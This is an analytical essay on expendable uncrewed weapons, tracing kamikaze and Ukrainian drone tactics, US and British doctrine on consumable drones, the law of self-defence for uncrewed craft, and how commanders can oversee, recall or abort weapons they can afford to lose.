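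Japan relied on large coordinated attacks at Okinawa. Its largest raid, on 6 and 7 April 1945, combined 355 suicide planes with 340 escorts and conventional attackers and hit 33 ships. The American carrier group Task Force 58 did much better between February and April, when only 9 of the 64 suicide planes that attacked it got through. The US Navy gave several reasons for this, including the lack of large coordinated attacks on the group.

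Both sides in Ukraine now use long-range drones to exhaust air defences. About 10% of Ukrainian strike drones reach their targets in Russia, according to RUSI research summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Against a well-defended target, Ukraine often has to launch more than 100 drones along a single route to exhaust the defences there before sending cruise missiles or larger drones to destroy it. On the night of 23 March 2026, Russia launched 948 one-way attack drones, more than in the first six months of 2023. Peterson says one aim is to use up Ukraine's surface-to-air missiles before Russian missiles arrive.

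An attacker can achieve the same result with decoys, which only need to look dangerous enough for the defenders to shoot at them. Russia mixes its attack drones with Gerberas, cheap foam-and-plywood aircraft that often carry no warhead. An armed drone also serves as a decoy if the defenders fire a far more expensive missile at it.

Decoys don't have to be uncrewed. In October 1944 Japan sent a force including four carriers, with only 116 aircraft between them, to lure an American fleet away from the Philippine landings. The trick worked, and all four carriers sank. The sailors surely wanted to live, but the admirals had stopped giving much weight to the ships' survival. (Suicide pilots' escorts also served as decoys, for American fighters.)

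Saturation works less well once the defender also has cheap, expendable machines. By April 2026, interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $3,000 accounted for about 70% of Ukraine's shootdowns of Gerans, Russia's version of the Shahed. Russia turned to faster jet-powered versions. Ukraine was shooting down 55% of these in late September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*) and 80% by 6 December (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia therefore had to launch five jet drones for each one that got past the defences, up from about 2.2 in September. Ukraine's commander-in-chief still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

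### Drawing fire and chasing individuals

Defenders reveal their positions when they fire, so a force willing to lose a scout can send one forward solely to draw fire. Japanese scout planes probed the line of American destroyers off Okinawa for gaps, though their pilots presumably hoped to return.

Russia's infantry tactics come close to scouting by drawing fire. Inside Unmanned Systems describes small teams that creep or dash forward on foot, on mopeds or on horses and suffer appalling losses. A few find a gap by chance, and others follow them through it. The soldiers want to survive, but this makes little difference to the tactic because their commanders are willing to lose them. Such tactics are easier to order when a machine has no crew, but commanders evidently order them for people too.

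Cheap drones also let a pilot chase one person. In The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), Meskov, a Ukrainian soldier and drone pilot, describes how an FPV drone followed him into a building, bounced off his helmet and exploded by his leg. A crewed aircraft could not have followed him inside, and few commanders would have spent an expensive missile on him. Both armies now have enough FPV drones that pilots sometimes use several on a single foot soldier.

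Ukraine funds its drone units through a points system that rewards casualties, much as a reward function rewards a program for certain behavior. It is doubtful that causing casualties is a good use of drones. Ryan O'Leary, who leads a volunteer unit in Ukraine's army, would rather reward control of terrain. He argues that Russia has made gains in the drone war by hunting supply vehicles, repair crews and drone teams.

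Russian pilots have also chased civilians near the front so often that observers call it a "human safari", according to the Institute for the Study of War. In the formal models, a weapon whose loss matters little could wait to confirm its target. An FPV pilot has live video and is not aboard the drone, so he should be able to take that care. In these attacks, the pilots' low regard for the people they killed mattered far more than any need to hurry.

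### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, mainly supplying troops and evacuating the wounded. The military planned to buy 25,000 in the first half of the year, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. In an interview cited by Peterson, a Ukrainian marine commander said that drones were a threat up to 25 km behind the front in his area, which made daytime supply runs close to suicidal. He said that only air and ground drones now made his unit's deliveries.

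The same robot can be expendable on the way out but not on the way back, because its load changes. Losing a machine that carries food and ammunition is tolerable, but the robot that evacuated Meskov was carrying a wounded man, so its operator had the same reason for caution as an ambulance driver.

Robots have also taken part in assaults. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with none of its infantry present. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that aerial and ground drones had captured a Russian position without any soldiers. An infantryman accepting a surrender has to worry about a hidden grenade, while a robot's operator can wait and watch, so this may be the war's best example of restraint becoming easier when losing the attacking unit matters less. However, both reports come from Ukraine, which benefits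 from them, and neither shows how often people try to surrender to a machine and fail.

### Where caution returns

Japan's suicide pilots were careful until the last few seconds. Their manual told them to make "every effort" to avoid losses to fighters and gunfire on the way in. They hid in cloud, attacked at dusk and followed American planes home to confuse the radar. An attacker who doesn't care about surviving the attack still has to survive long enough to hit the target, and Omohundro makes the same argument about machines.

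Their commanders also protected aircraft on the ground. On 21 October 1944, American planes destroyed the first six suicide fighters before they could take off. The Center for Naval Analyses finds that strikes on airfields destroyed as many Japanese aircraft as air combat did. In July 1945, Japan cut back its suicide attacks to save planes for the expected invasion. With few replacements coming, even aircraft meant for suicide attacks were worth preserving.

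A disposable weapon may also depend on a launcher that isn't disposable. Japan's Ohka was a rocket-powered suicide plane that could reach 400 miles per hour, but a slow bomber had to carry it close to its target. On 21 March 1945, American fighters shot down all 16 bombers in the first group before any released its Ohka. During the campaign, American crews saw only 13 Ohkas in flight, and four hit ships.

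In Ukraine, skilled pilots are scarcer than drones. The best FPV pilots do no other duties, and Jajcay thought the standard five-week course too short. Destroying one vehicle can take thirty drones, which cost only $15,000 at $500 each but require thirty flights by a skilled pilot. Russia has recognised the pilots' value, and its Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to Forces News. Pilots therefore work from fortified positions a few miles behind the front. In a 2025 exercise against British and Estonian troops, a team that included about ten Ukrainian operators used dummy rounds to "destroy" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day. The opposing force never found the operators, who could fly the drones without regard for losing them because they were so well hidden themselves.

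### Few of these weapons chose their own targets

Most of the record from Ukraine concerns weapons that people direct. Peterson writes that pilots must fly FPV drones by hand, and long-range drones generally head for targets that people picked before launch. Software that lets drones cooperate or act alone could ease the pilot shortage, but Inside Unmanned Systems reports that only a minority of working systems have it. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones now carry out 95% of battlefield strikes. That figure is therefore almost no evidence of how autonomous weapons perform.

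In one respect Japan's suicide pilots are a closer comparison, because they chose their own targets after take-off. The Center for Naval Analyses studied them because a missile with an "electronic brain" might behave much like a pilot intent on crashing into a ship. Carriers were meant to be the main targets, but the study's tables show that the share of pilots who attacked one fell from 15% in the Philippines to 5% at Okinawa. Some of the fall was deliberate, since the Japanese army had told its pilots to attack transports. But many poorly trained pilots dived at the first sizeable ship they saw, usually a destroyer on watch far from the main fleet.

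Japanese commanders had trouble finding out what their suicide pilots had hit. The pilots could not report back, so the commanders relied on escort pilots, who were trying to survive and greatly exaggerated the damage. Headquarters believed them, underestimated the American fleet and kept the attacks going. A one-way weapon that selects its own target creates the same problem, because the evidence of what it chose is lost when it explodes unless it transmits a record first or another aircraft observes the attack.

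## What doctrine and law say about losing and defending uncrewed systems

American and British defence planners now want their forces to treat many uncrewed systems as disposable. Their published rules are much vaguer about how forces should then act, such as whether a machine should wait longer before firing or may kill somebody to save itself. Rules of engagement, the orders that settle such matters for a particular unit, are mostly secret, so the official texts show what governments permit but only occasionally what their units do.

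### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid update could compress testing or leave commanders and operators less room for judgement. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the Pentagon may have replaced the 2023 wording since then.

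The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is mainly about weapons that hit the wrong thing. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area they intended, or else break off or request operator input. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming and decoys, but designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. Losing the weapon doesn't count as an unintended engagement, though the directive's definition of safety rules mentions loss of equipment alongside injury and environmental damage.

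A designer will therefore find no guidance there on how heavily to penalise a weapon for its own loss. Two versions of Falco, one trained with no such penalty and the other with a large one, would face the same review. But testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would presumably include ramming that a program had learned on its own. The armed services must also test a weapon even if they have set no requirement for it to survive.

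A weapon's price doesn't affect whether it needs special approval either. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces use them. The table applies the rules to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-way drone that a pilot steers into its target | No | Manually guided munitions fall outside the directive |
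| One-way drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| One-way drone that searches for any tank of one model | Yes | A model of tank is too broad to count as a specific target group |
| Supervised gun protecting a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack | No | Exempt as defence against a time-critical or saturation attack |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed boat from other craft | No | Exempt, whatever the kind of attack |
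| The same gun, set to select people as targets | Yes | The exemption covers only materiel, or equipment |

The exemption for the crewed ship covers only attacks that are time-critical or might overwhelm the defences, while the exemption for the uncrewed boat has no such limit. The 2012 version of the directive had no exemption for defending uncrewed craft. The Pentagon may have reasoned that sailors can defend their own ship against a slow attack, while a boat with nobody aboard needs an automatic gun for any attack. Still, it is odd that a gun can need less scrutiny when it defends an uncrewed boat than when it defends a crew. The word "materiel" also protects people less than it seems to, because it includes a helicopter with people aboard.

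Even if the gun is exempt from review, anyone who uses it must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. If a weapon does require senior review, the deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

In an October report by a congressional watchdog, Pentagon officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities don't always follow the department's AI guidelines closely (as described in Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). These guidelines cover AI in general, but the directive requires autonomous weapons to comply with the department's AI principles, so lapses would matter for them too.

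### The order that made small drones consumable

The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), an order from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 10 July, deals with loss much more directly. Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". The services must now account for drones weighing up to 55 pounds as consumable commodities rather than durable property. On paper, this removes the reason soldiers dreaded flying the "flying FLIPL". Hegseth wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, and told senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's "instinctive risk-aversion".

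The order also moved authority down the ranks. Colonels and Navy captains may approve small drones for use, buy them, test them and train with them, but can't delegate this authority. The first general or admiral above them can approve large purchases of American-made drones. These changes don't affect who may order an attack, and the order contains nothing on rules of engagement. Colonels may test small autonomous drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the environment is controlled. A colonel can therefore plan on losing drones, but needs separate authority to let them choose what to attack.

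The order's software provisions are harder to reconcile with the directive. Hegseth wanted units to be able to update a drone's software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check, and to collect data each day to retrain its AI models overnight. The directive requires appropriate testing of changes to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and a substantially different algorithm can require a new senior review. One night's retraining could change how readily a drone risks itself or how long it looks before attacking, and a cybersecurity check would not reveal either change. The directive still applies to these drones, but officials rated on speed will be tempted to call every update minor.

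Reclassifying drones as consumables won't by itself change what soldiers do. A unit with only six drones left before its next delivery will be careful with them, even if its property book lists them as consumables. The order also doesn't reclassify larger aircraft. *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes a plan to buy vast numbers of cheap, disposable drones and fewer, more expensive uncrewed combat vehicles. In June 2026 the Pentagon put one manager in charge of a portfolio of unmanned systems (Department of Defense, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026).

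### Uncrewed wingmen and the British mix

Uncrewed wingmen, which the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft, belong to the expensive group. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000 of them, two for each of 500 crewed fighters. He expected each to cost about a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $25 million to $30 million, which is at or above the House bill's price cap for survivable aircraft. A wingman might be cheap compared with a fighter and its pilot, but losing ten in a week would still cost a squadron at least $250 million.

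British planners have been more explicit about how much of a force they expect to lose. The *Strategic Defence Review* of 2025 called for much faster progress towards aircraft carriers that combine crewed F-35B fighters, autonomous aircraft that fly with them, and single-use drones. For the Army, it proposed a "20-40-40" mix, as quoted by Army Technology. Crewed platforms would make up 20% and control the 40% that is reusable, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The remaining 40% would be consumables, such as shells, rockets, missiles and one-way drones.

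The formula leaves open what these are percentages of. They can't be percentages of the number of items, because any army with a stock of artillery shells is already almost entirely consumable by that count. Shares of spending or of fighting power make more sense, but they lead to very different armies. If half the money went on crewed vehicles that provided a fifth of the fighting power, the Army could meet the target for fighting power but miss the one for spending by a long way.

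The 20% with crews may also become more valuable under this plan. If one crewed vehicle controls two reusable ones, destroying it would kill the crew and might leave two working machines with nobody to direct them. Commanders would have good reason to keep the crewed vehicles well back and send everything else forward. The review is a judgement about what is likely to be needed, and the Army was still rebuilding after giving much of its older equipment to Ukraine.

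### China's test of an unacceptable weapon

China has published little comparable material on how many machines it expects to lose, but it has told other governments which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. In papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, work without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected.

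China's definition does not consider whether a weapon is designed to destroy itself. It would not rule out a one-way drone that hunts for targets alone if the operator could call it off. The definition would exclude very few weapons that any army would want, because a commander has little use for a machine that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately. The Chinese papers are diplomatic documents, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese units train to do.

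### Arkin's case for a robot that holds its fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks that machines with no need to protect themselves could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a man reach into his coat has to decide quickly whether to shoot, because waiting for a clearer view could be fatal. A robot can wait to see whether the man takes out a gun or identity papers, because the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier if he fired. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that self-preservation need not be a robot's foremost drive, or a drive at all, and that a commander could sacrifice the robot where appropriate.

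His other reasons include better sensors and the absence of fear and anger. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general in which 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating them.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack before the weapon can fire. He did not assume that a robot would be careful merely because it was unafraid. The robot can fire only if the attack breaks none of the prohibitions that programmers have derived from the law of war and the robot's orders positively require it.

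The US government similarly listed "reducing the need for immediate fires in self-defense" among the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in a 2018 paper for the same United Nations talks. Troops who send a robot ahead are less exposed, so they less often have to shoot at something they have not identified. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli (2014) also points out that people often kill to avoid being killed, while a robot can wait to use force until someone or something has established that the target is legitimate.

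### Objections to Arkin, and his replies

As the waiting inequality showed, a weapon whose loss matters little will observe a target for longer before firing only if its designers or commanders care enough about avoiding a wrongful killing. Arkin's governor is meant to build in that concern, but an army can leave it out, loosen its prohibitions or order it switched off. Arkin's design also lets an operator override it after explicitly accepting responsibility. Being out of danger does not ensure restraint, since Russian pilots use small drones to hunt civilians who pose no danger to them.

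Waiting can also make the mission fail. If the man at the checkpoint has a bomb and the robot waits, the blast may destroy the robot and kill the soldiers behind it. Arkin wanted robots to work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them, so even a robot that ignores its own survival has human lives to protect. His argument works best when the robot is some distance ahead of friendly forces. He accepted such limits and proposed narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings and countering snipers.

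The computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubts that a robot could identify civilians even if it waited before firing. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because the law mostly defines a civilian as somebody who is not a combatant. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) gives the example of a mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person might understand the scene at once, whereas a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the same problem about surrender, since recognising a surrender requires recognising intent.

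More time helps only if each new look provides new information. Suppose a program identifies people correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, taking three looks and going with the majority raises its accuracy to about 90%. If it misreads the toy gun for the same reason every time, its accuracy stays at 80% however many looks it takes. Sharkey's objection is mostly about this second kind of mistake.

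Arkin replies that a robot doesn't have to behave perfectly, only better than actual soldiers do under fire, and he thinks researchers could achieve this for narrow tasks. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he supports a moratorium until the technology meets that standard, but opposes a ban because it would give up the chance of saving civilians. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't answer Sharkey, who thinks machines will fall short of the human standard as well.

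Remote pilots are a better comparison than soldiers at a checkpoint, because they already have much of the safety that Arkin wants to exploit. On 29 August 2021 an American crew used a Reaper to follow a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. The strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigator blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The Reaper had nobody aboard to protect, but a bomb had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport three days earlier, and the commanders feared another. The Reaper gave them time but did not relieve that fear, and hours of watching made them more certain of a mistaken judgement.

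Arkin's argument therefore seems right about one cause of wrongful killing, which is frightened people shooting to survive. How many civilians removing self-preservation would save depends on how much of the killing has that cause, which the 2006 survey of attitudes can't establish.

### Whether an uncrewed craft may defend itself

A machine has no life to defend, so the right of individual self-defense does not apply to it. Any right to use force to protect it must belong to its operator, the unit or the state.

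When states are at war, each side's armed forces may attack the other's whether or not they pose a threat at that moment, so an uncrewed fighter can shoot down an enemy jet without a self-defence justification. The difficult cases come in peacetime, in confrontations short of war, and when the people interfering with a machine are civilians.

American rules are fairly permissive about using force to defend drones. The unclassified part of the *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) gives commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent includes threatening imminent force against US forces or designated property, or threatening force to impede those forces' mission. Under this wording, an attack on a drone can justify a forceful response even if the attack endangers nobody, but the response must be necessary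 and proportionate.

British soldiers work under a stricter rule outside combat. Card Alpha, their standard guidance, allows them to open fire on a person only if that person is endangering life, or is about to, and there is no other way to prevent it. A soldier following the card could not shoot a man just for smashing a drone. The soldier could shoot if losing the drone would directly endanger somebody, perhaps because it was the only means of detecting an ambush, but would have to show that the facts supported this.

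In an armed conflict, a civilian who attacks a military robot can lose protection from attack. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes the view that harming military operations can be enough, even if nobody dies. The act must also be meant to help one side against the other. A man who disables a supply robot for the enemy may therefore be a lawful target, while a boy who steals one to sell its batteries is not. The Red Cross also says that soldiers should use no more force against a lawful target than the circumstances require, though some military lawyers reject this limit. A robot's software would have to distinguish the saboteur from the thief, the same kind of problem Sharkey raised.

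International law has not settled whether the lack of a crew matters when one state attacks another's uncrewed system. The United Nations definition of aggression, adopted in 1974, includes an attack on another state's land, sea or air forces and does not mention whether anybody is aboard. In 2003 the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence, but that ship had a crew. The court reserves self-defence for the gravest uses of force, while the United States claims the right against any illegal use of force. Shooting down one drone would therefore probably justify self-defence under the American view, but might not under the court's.

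Uncrewed vessels are also harder to classify as warships, because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew under military discipline. The Pentagon nevertheless called the Navy glider that China took in 2016 a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other state could lawfully seize it, but the Navy did not shoot to keep it.

### Reading hostile intent

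A sailor watching a fast boat approach has to judge whether its crew means to attack, and the fear of being wrong pushes the sailor towards shooting. A commander could reasonably order an uncrewed boat to let the other side shoot first, which would be a hard order to give to sailors. Suppose the uncrewed boat is worth $250,000 and there is a 10% chance that the approaching crew is hostile. Holding fire would cost the owner $25,000 on average, even if every hostile crew destroyed the boat. Firing at once would carry a 90% chance of shooting at people who had no intention of attacking.

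The American rules allow this, because higher commanders can add restrictions for a particular mission. But there are reasons not to make such a rule universal. The drone may be escorting a crewed ship, or carrying equipment that its owner can't let an enemy capture. An opponent who learned of the rule could also destroy one machine after another without risk, and evidence from wargames suggests people are already quicker to fire at drones.

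By contrast, the directive's exemption for guns on uncrewed craft favours machines that defend themselves readily. American rules of engagement are secret, so outsiders can only infer from incidents whether commanders set stricter rules for these guns than for crewed ships.

### Whether the law demands more care when no soldier is at risk

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not civilians. They must also take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians when choosing weapons and methods. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Britain said when it ratified the protocol that "feasible" means what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

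The danger to an attacker's own soldiers has usually counted as one of those considerations. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, pilots often stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences. On 14 April they bombed a convoy near Djakovica that turned out to include refugees, and killed about 70 people. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found nothing unlawful in flying that high and recommended no investigation of the attack, but it said the aircrew could have benefited from examining the convoy from a lower altitude.

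An uncrewed aircraft could have flown lower without endangering a pilot. If the crew's safety was the only reason to stay high, removing the crew makes the closer look feasible, so the same legal duty now requires it.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* supports part of this conclusion. It lists risk to a commander's own forces as a reason why a precaution may not be feasible, and that reason is weaker when the aircraft has no crew. But it also lists the effect on the mission and the cost in time, resources or money, so on the American reading a commander may still weigh the price of the aircraft. Flying a $500 drone low puts little money at risk, but the fleet could lose a Triton that way and nobody is going to replace it.

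Philosophers disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state fighting terrorism should put its own soldiers' lives ahead of those of civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must take risks to protect civilians, whichever side the civilians belong to. Much of this dispute does not apply when there is no soldier to endanger, because even someone who accepts Kasher and Yadlin's ranking of lives has no reason to put a machine ahead of a bystander.

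Others think existing law is enough. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the ordinary rules can govern autonomous weapons without a special ban. On this view, the law needs no separate, higher standard for uncrewed weapons, because a reasonable commander would take the extra precautions once they became feasible. The two positions differ little in practice when a machine can wait safely, but they differ more when commanders disagree about what would be lost by waiting, since a general standard leaves that judgement to them.

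Battery life limits how long many one-way drones can wait. A small drone that has flown ten minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle may have only a few minutes left to watch it, and it can't return afterwards. The pilot has little time to be careful, even though losing the drone is acceptable. If a second drone is available, the pilot can let the first one fall in an empty field and send the other to keep watching. Whether the law requires this depends on how many drones the unit has left.

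## Commanders' oversight of weapons they can afford to lose

A commander can stop a cheap uncrewed weapon by deliberately crashing it, which is hardly an option with a crew aboard. But people also have fewer reasons to check on a weapon they don't mind losing. There is little direct evidence for either effect. The closest sources are equipment manuals, manufacturers' claims and studies of people supervising machines without live weapons.

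### How the checks disappear

If an army replaces a few expensive reusable drones with thousands of cheap ones, its generals won't have time to review every new $500 model, so they will leave that to lower-ranking officers, as the July 2025 order did for small drones. Colonels know their own units' needs better than a general, but each sees only a small part of the drones' record. A colonel whose drones hit the wrong vehicle twice in a year may blame bad luck, while staff at a headquarters that received forty such reports would suspect the software.

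An army can't train thousands of pilots, so it asks one person to direct many machines. A radio that resists jamming may cost more than the drone that carries it, so the army buys a cheap radio or none at all. These are sensible ways to save money, but they leave commanders knowing less about what their weapons are doing.

Cheap weapons also tend to be tested less. The owner of a $16 million Reaper has good reason to test its software thoroughly to avoid a crash, and those tests also show whether the aircraft obeys orders. When a crash costs $500, an army may be tempted to wait and discover faults in combat. Yet a low price could also allow far more testing. If a drone obeys 20 recall orders out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Even if every trial destroyed a $500 drone, those 300 trials would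 cost only $150,000. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a commentary by Richard Drake, cites an estimate that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, so the army would have to repeat the trials four to nine times a year.

Commanders may also stop investigating losses. An inquiry can show why a machine went down, though there was good reason to end the property investigations that US soldiers dreaded. Suppose a brigade loses 600 drones a week to jamming, gunfire and crashes, and five of them each week ignored a recall order first. Nobody would notice those five without looking. If officers examined 30 randomly chosen losses each week, they would have a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five, and a 92% chance of picking at least one such drone over ten weeks. That is far less work than investigating every loss, though it helps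 only if the drones send back enough data to show what happened.

The US Army has committed to a million small drones by 2028, but The Cipher Brief's *America Is Buying an Army It Cannot Command* (2026) argues that no Pentagon office has explicit authority to resolve conflicts between a commander's orders and the safety limits in a vendor's software. In its hypothetical example, a targeting program blocks a strike and the commander has 60 seconds to get an override. The article is an opinion piece, and it goes too far in claiming that the Pentagon has not decided who will authorise the drones to fire, since rules of engagement and Directive 3000.09 already govern that. Its narrower claim about conflicts over software limits is plausible. Without a settled procedure, the decision would fall to whichever officer or lawyer could be reached, and commanders might come to prefer software with fewer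 limits.

### Whether expected losses dull judgement

In Small Wars Journal, Giordano and Bitterman argue that operators, commanders and political leaders may become less sensitive to losing machines when those losses are already part of the plan. They think this could change how an organisation calculates risk, encourage it to favour numbers over selectiveness, and hide how repeated small operations add to the danger of escalation. They also warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when thousands of weapons operate at once and their software changes within days.

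They offer no survey, experiment or case in support, so this is reasoning rather than a finding. People probably do get used to losing machines, since players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were already joking about a single lost Predator. But an officer ought to stay fairly calm about losing a $500 drone. The reasoning is weaker for the worry that indifference to the machine will turn into indifference to the people near its target, since a surgeon can throw away gloves after every operation without becoming careless about patients.

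Researchers could test this by putting officers through simulated missions in which half the officers lose many drones and the other half lose none. They could then show everyone the same ambiguous target and compare how long each group spends checking it. If the officers who had lost many drones spent less time, Giordano and Bitterman's argument would apply to how officers check targets as well as to hardware.

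### A machine nobody needs to save

A commander who suspects that a crewed bomber is about to hit the wrong building can only order the crew to stop and hope that they hear. If nobody is aboard, the commander may also be able to destroy the aircraft. Suppose the commander would give up $50 million of equipment to prevent the mistaken attack. Destroying a $35,000 LUCAS drone is then worthwhile if there is more than a 0.07% chance that it is about to make the mistake. For a $16 million Reaper, the chance would have to exceed 32%. (Both figures ignore the value of the mission, which would raise them.)

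Commanders can also order a retreat more easily, because nobody needs rescuing and they lose little by leaving a damaged machine behind. They may also have longer to think. A loitering munition is an expendable drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, and one British model, Fire Shadow, could stay in the air for six hours, according to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*. Small one-way drones can fly for much less time, and extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the mistaken Reaper strike in Kabul showed.

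Commanders pull crewed aircraft out of danger partly to save the crew, and that caution sometimes protects people on the ground too. A cheap aircraft with no crew is easier to stop, but its commander loses that motive for calling off a doubtful attack. Lin-Greenberg found that officers were more willing to launch a raid with a drone, but he did not ask whether they would also be quicker to call it back.

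### When the link fails

Recalling a drone requires a working link, so it matters what the drone does without one. That behavior is often a setting. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the widely used PX4 drone autopilot, lists the options: the drone can ignore the failure, circle or hover, fly home, land, stop its motors, or turn off all its controllers. For most failures, it first waits in place for a short time so the operator can step in.

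DeltaQuad's drones fly home by default after 60 seconds without a link, according to the drone maker's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. DeltaQuad says many local laws require this setting and warns operators to check it before pausing a drone in flight. If they have turned the response off and the link fails during the pause, the drone will circle until the link returns or its battery runs low.

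These responses work much better for a camera drone than for a one-way weapon.

| Response to a lost link | Reusable camera drone | One-way armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | Usually the safest choice | Brings a live warhead back towards its own side |
| Circle or hover | Gives the link time to recover | Does the same, but may end with the warhead falling |
| Land | The owner may be able to collect it | Leaves explosives for anyone to find |
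| Shut down in the air | Destroys the drone | Drops the warhead wherever the drone happens to be |
| Continue the mission | Risks losing the drone | Attacks with no chance of recall |

Whether an owner sets an aircraft to return or continue when jammed depends heavily on the cost of losing it. An owner who wants it back will have it fly home, which also preserves the chance to reconsider the mission. An owner who has already written it off gains little from its return, and an enemy who learns that it turns back when jammed can defeat it with a cheap transmitter. Both are reasons to let it continue. A weapon can therefore become impossible to recall because of a setting chosen before launch, even if none of its software resists orders.

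Matthew Corbett proposes a middle course for reconnaissance drones in a collection published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. A jammed drone would carry on with tasks its commander had set before launch, then fly back towards the place where it lost contact until it could report its findings and receive new orders. Corbett says that the necessary technology exists but that no single military drone combines all of it. Even the owner of a cheap drone would have a reason to want it to survive, because nobody can act on a target it never reports.

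A drone can also go astray while its own instruments show nothing wrong. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and a senior Latvian official resigned over it. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official said Russia was diverting such drones by spoofing, or sending false navigation signals. That August, NATO fighters shot down a drone over north-eastern Latvia because whoever launched it had not stopped it. Radio Svoboda's *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією* (2026) reports that the Latvian military blamed Russian electronic warfare for the drone's arrival.

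A geofence, a boundary programmed into the drone, should prevent such accidents, but it relies on the drone's estimate of its own position. If false signals place the drone over Russia, it can cross into Latvia without triggering the fence. PX4 also offers a flight-time limit, which works wherever the drone is. It wouldn't keep a drone out of a neighbouring country, but it would limit how long the error could last. In a one-way weapon, the timer would have to disarm the warhead instead of sending the drone home.

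### Breaking off an attack

With a working link, an operator can often cancel an attack quite late. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions, most of which manufacturers or other sources describe as having an abort function that an operator could use if, for example, a civilian appears. The catalogue relies on public claims because militaries release little about how operators use these weapons. In 2015, a representative of the Switchblade's maker said its operator could cancel an attack until about four seconds before detonation, according to C4ISRNET's *First, don't call them "kamikaze drones"* (2015). At 100 miles per hour, a munition covers about 180 metres in four seconds. The operator could cancel the attack if civilians were already near the target, but not if someone ran towards it in those last seconds.

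If the radar a Harpy is attacking switches off, the Harpy can abandon the strike without an operator and go back to circling. This saves the weapon for another attempt but does not protect people near a radar that keeps transmitting.

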